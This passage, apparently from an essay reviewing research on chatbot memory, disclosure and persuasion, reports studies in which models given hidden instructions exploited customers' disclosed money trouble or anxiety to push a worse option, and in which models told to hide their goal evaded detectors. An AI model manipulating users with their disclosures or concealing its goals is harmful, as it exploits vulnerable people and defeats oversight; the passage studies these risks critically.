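The evidence that personalisation draws out disclosure comes mainly from the memory version of the chatbot in the DeepMind trial. Participants made an average of 3.34 disclosures per conversation with it and 3.04 with the control version, a difference just short of significance (p = 0.052). Over five days, that is about 1.5 disclosures more than the control's 15, whereas a single additional conversation with the control would produce about three. A company would therefore learn more from one extra conversation with each user than from remembering five days of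 them. It could also ask users directly, as the chatbots of Zhan and colleagues did successfully.

Akbulut and colleagues did not test whether the extra disclosures made the memory more accurate. Facts such as a debt or a divorce would improve it, but more text about someone's day might not, since personality inference from interviews stopped improving after about 1,000 words.

There is better evidence that chatbots will use what people disclose against them. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, gave 15 models a hidden instruction to promote whichever of two options they would normally advise against. In one example, an airline customer choosing between a $420 refund and a $150 voucher mentioned that money was extremely tight. The model recommended the refund all 20 times without the instruction, but with it cited the customer's lack of money as a reason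 to take the voucher.

To separate this from ordinary sales talk, the researchers compared each message with one that said the opposite, such as "Money is not an issue for me right now." Across the nine models that anyone can download, the hidden goal increased the use of the customer's situation as leverage by 10.4 percentage points more for people short of money than for people who weren't, and by 6.7 points more for anxious people than for calm ones. Twelve of the 15 models exploited distress or money trouble in this way.

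Some models behaved much better. GPT-6.1 Sol promoted the hidden goal in at most 2.1% of its replies. GPT-5.4 mini promoted it more often, but was less likely to exploit a customer's lack of money than a customer's comfortable finances. Developers can therefore do a lot to break this link. Outsiders can help too, since a trained detector that read the customer's message and the reply distinguished exploitative from ordinary sales talk 83% of the time. But when the model was told to hide its goal, detectors trained on open sales talk were barely better than chance at telling whether a business had given it one.

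The customers in this test were invented, so it doesn't show whether exploiting a disclosure works on real people. Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which real people took advice from AI systems with hidden goals. The participants' odds of choosing the worse option rose five- to eightfold. This suggests hidden goals are dangerous, but not that the danger comes from using personal information.

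It is also unclear whether influence leads to more disclosure. Closeness and disclosure rose together over the five days, but time spent with the chatbot could have caused both, and Akbulut and colleagues don't claim that one caused the other.

With the effects measured so far, the loop would be weak. If 10% more disclosure made a profile 10% more valuable, a profile that had added 0.43 points to the persuasive effect would now add 0.47. The loop could matter more over months, because disclosures to the memory version were rising faster than those to the control. It could also matter more for sales, where one disclosed debt may be worth more than a full list of someone's demographics.

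A better test would randomly assign people to use a chatbot with memory on or off for several months. The chatbot would then recommend a randomly chosen product to everyone, using the stored history for half of each group and ignoring it for the other half. Comparing the halves within each group would measure how much the history helps the chatbot persuade people. Comparing the two groups when the history is ignored would show whether months of being remembered had made people easier to influence.
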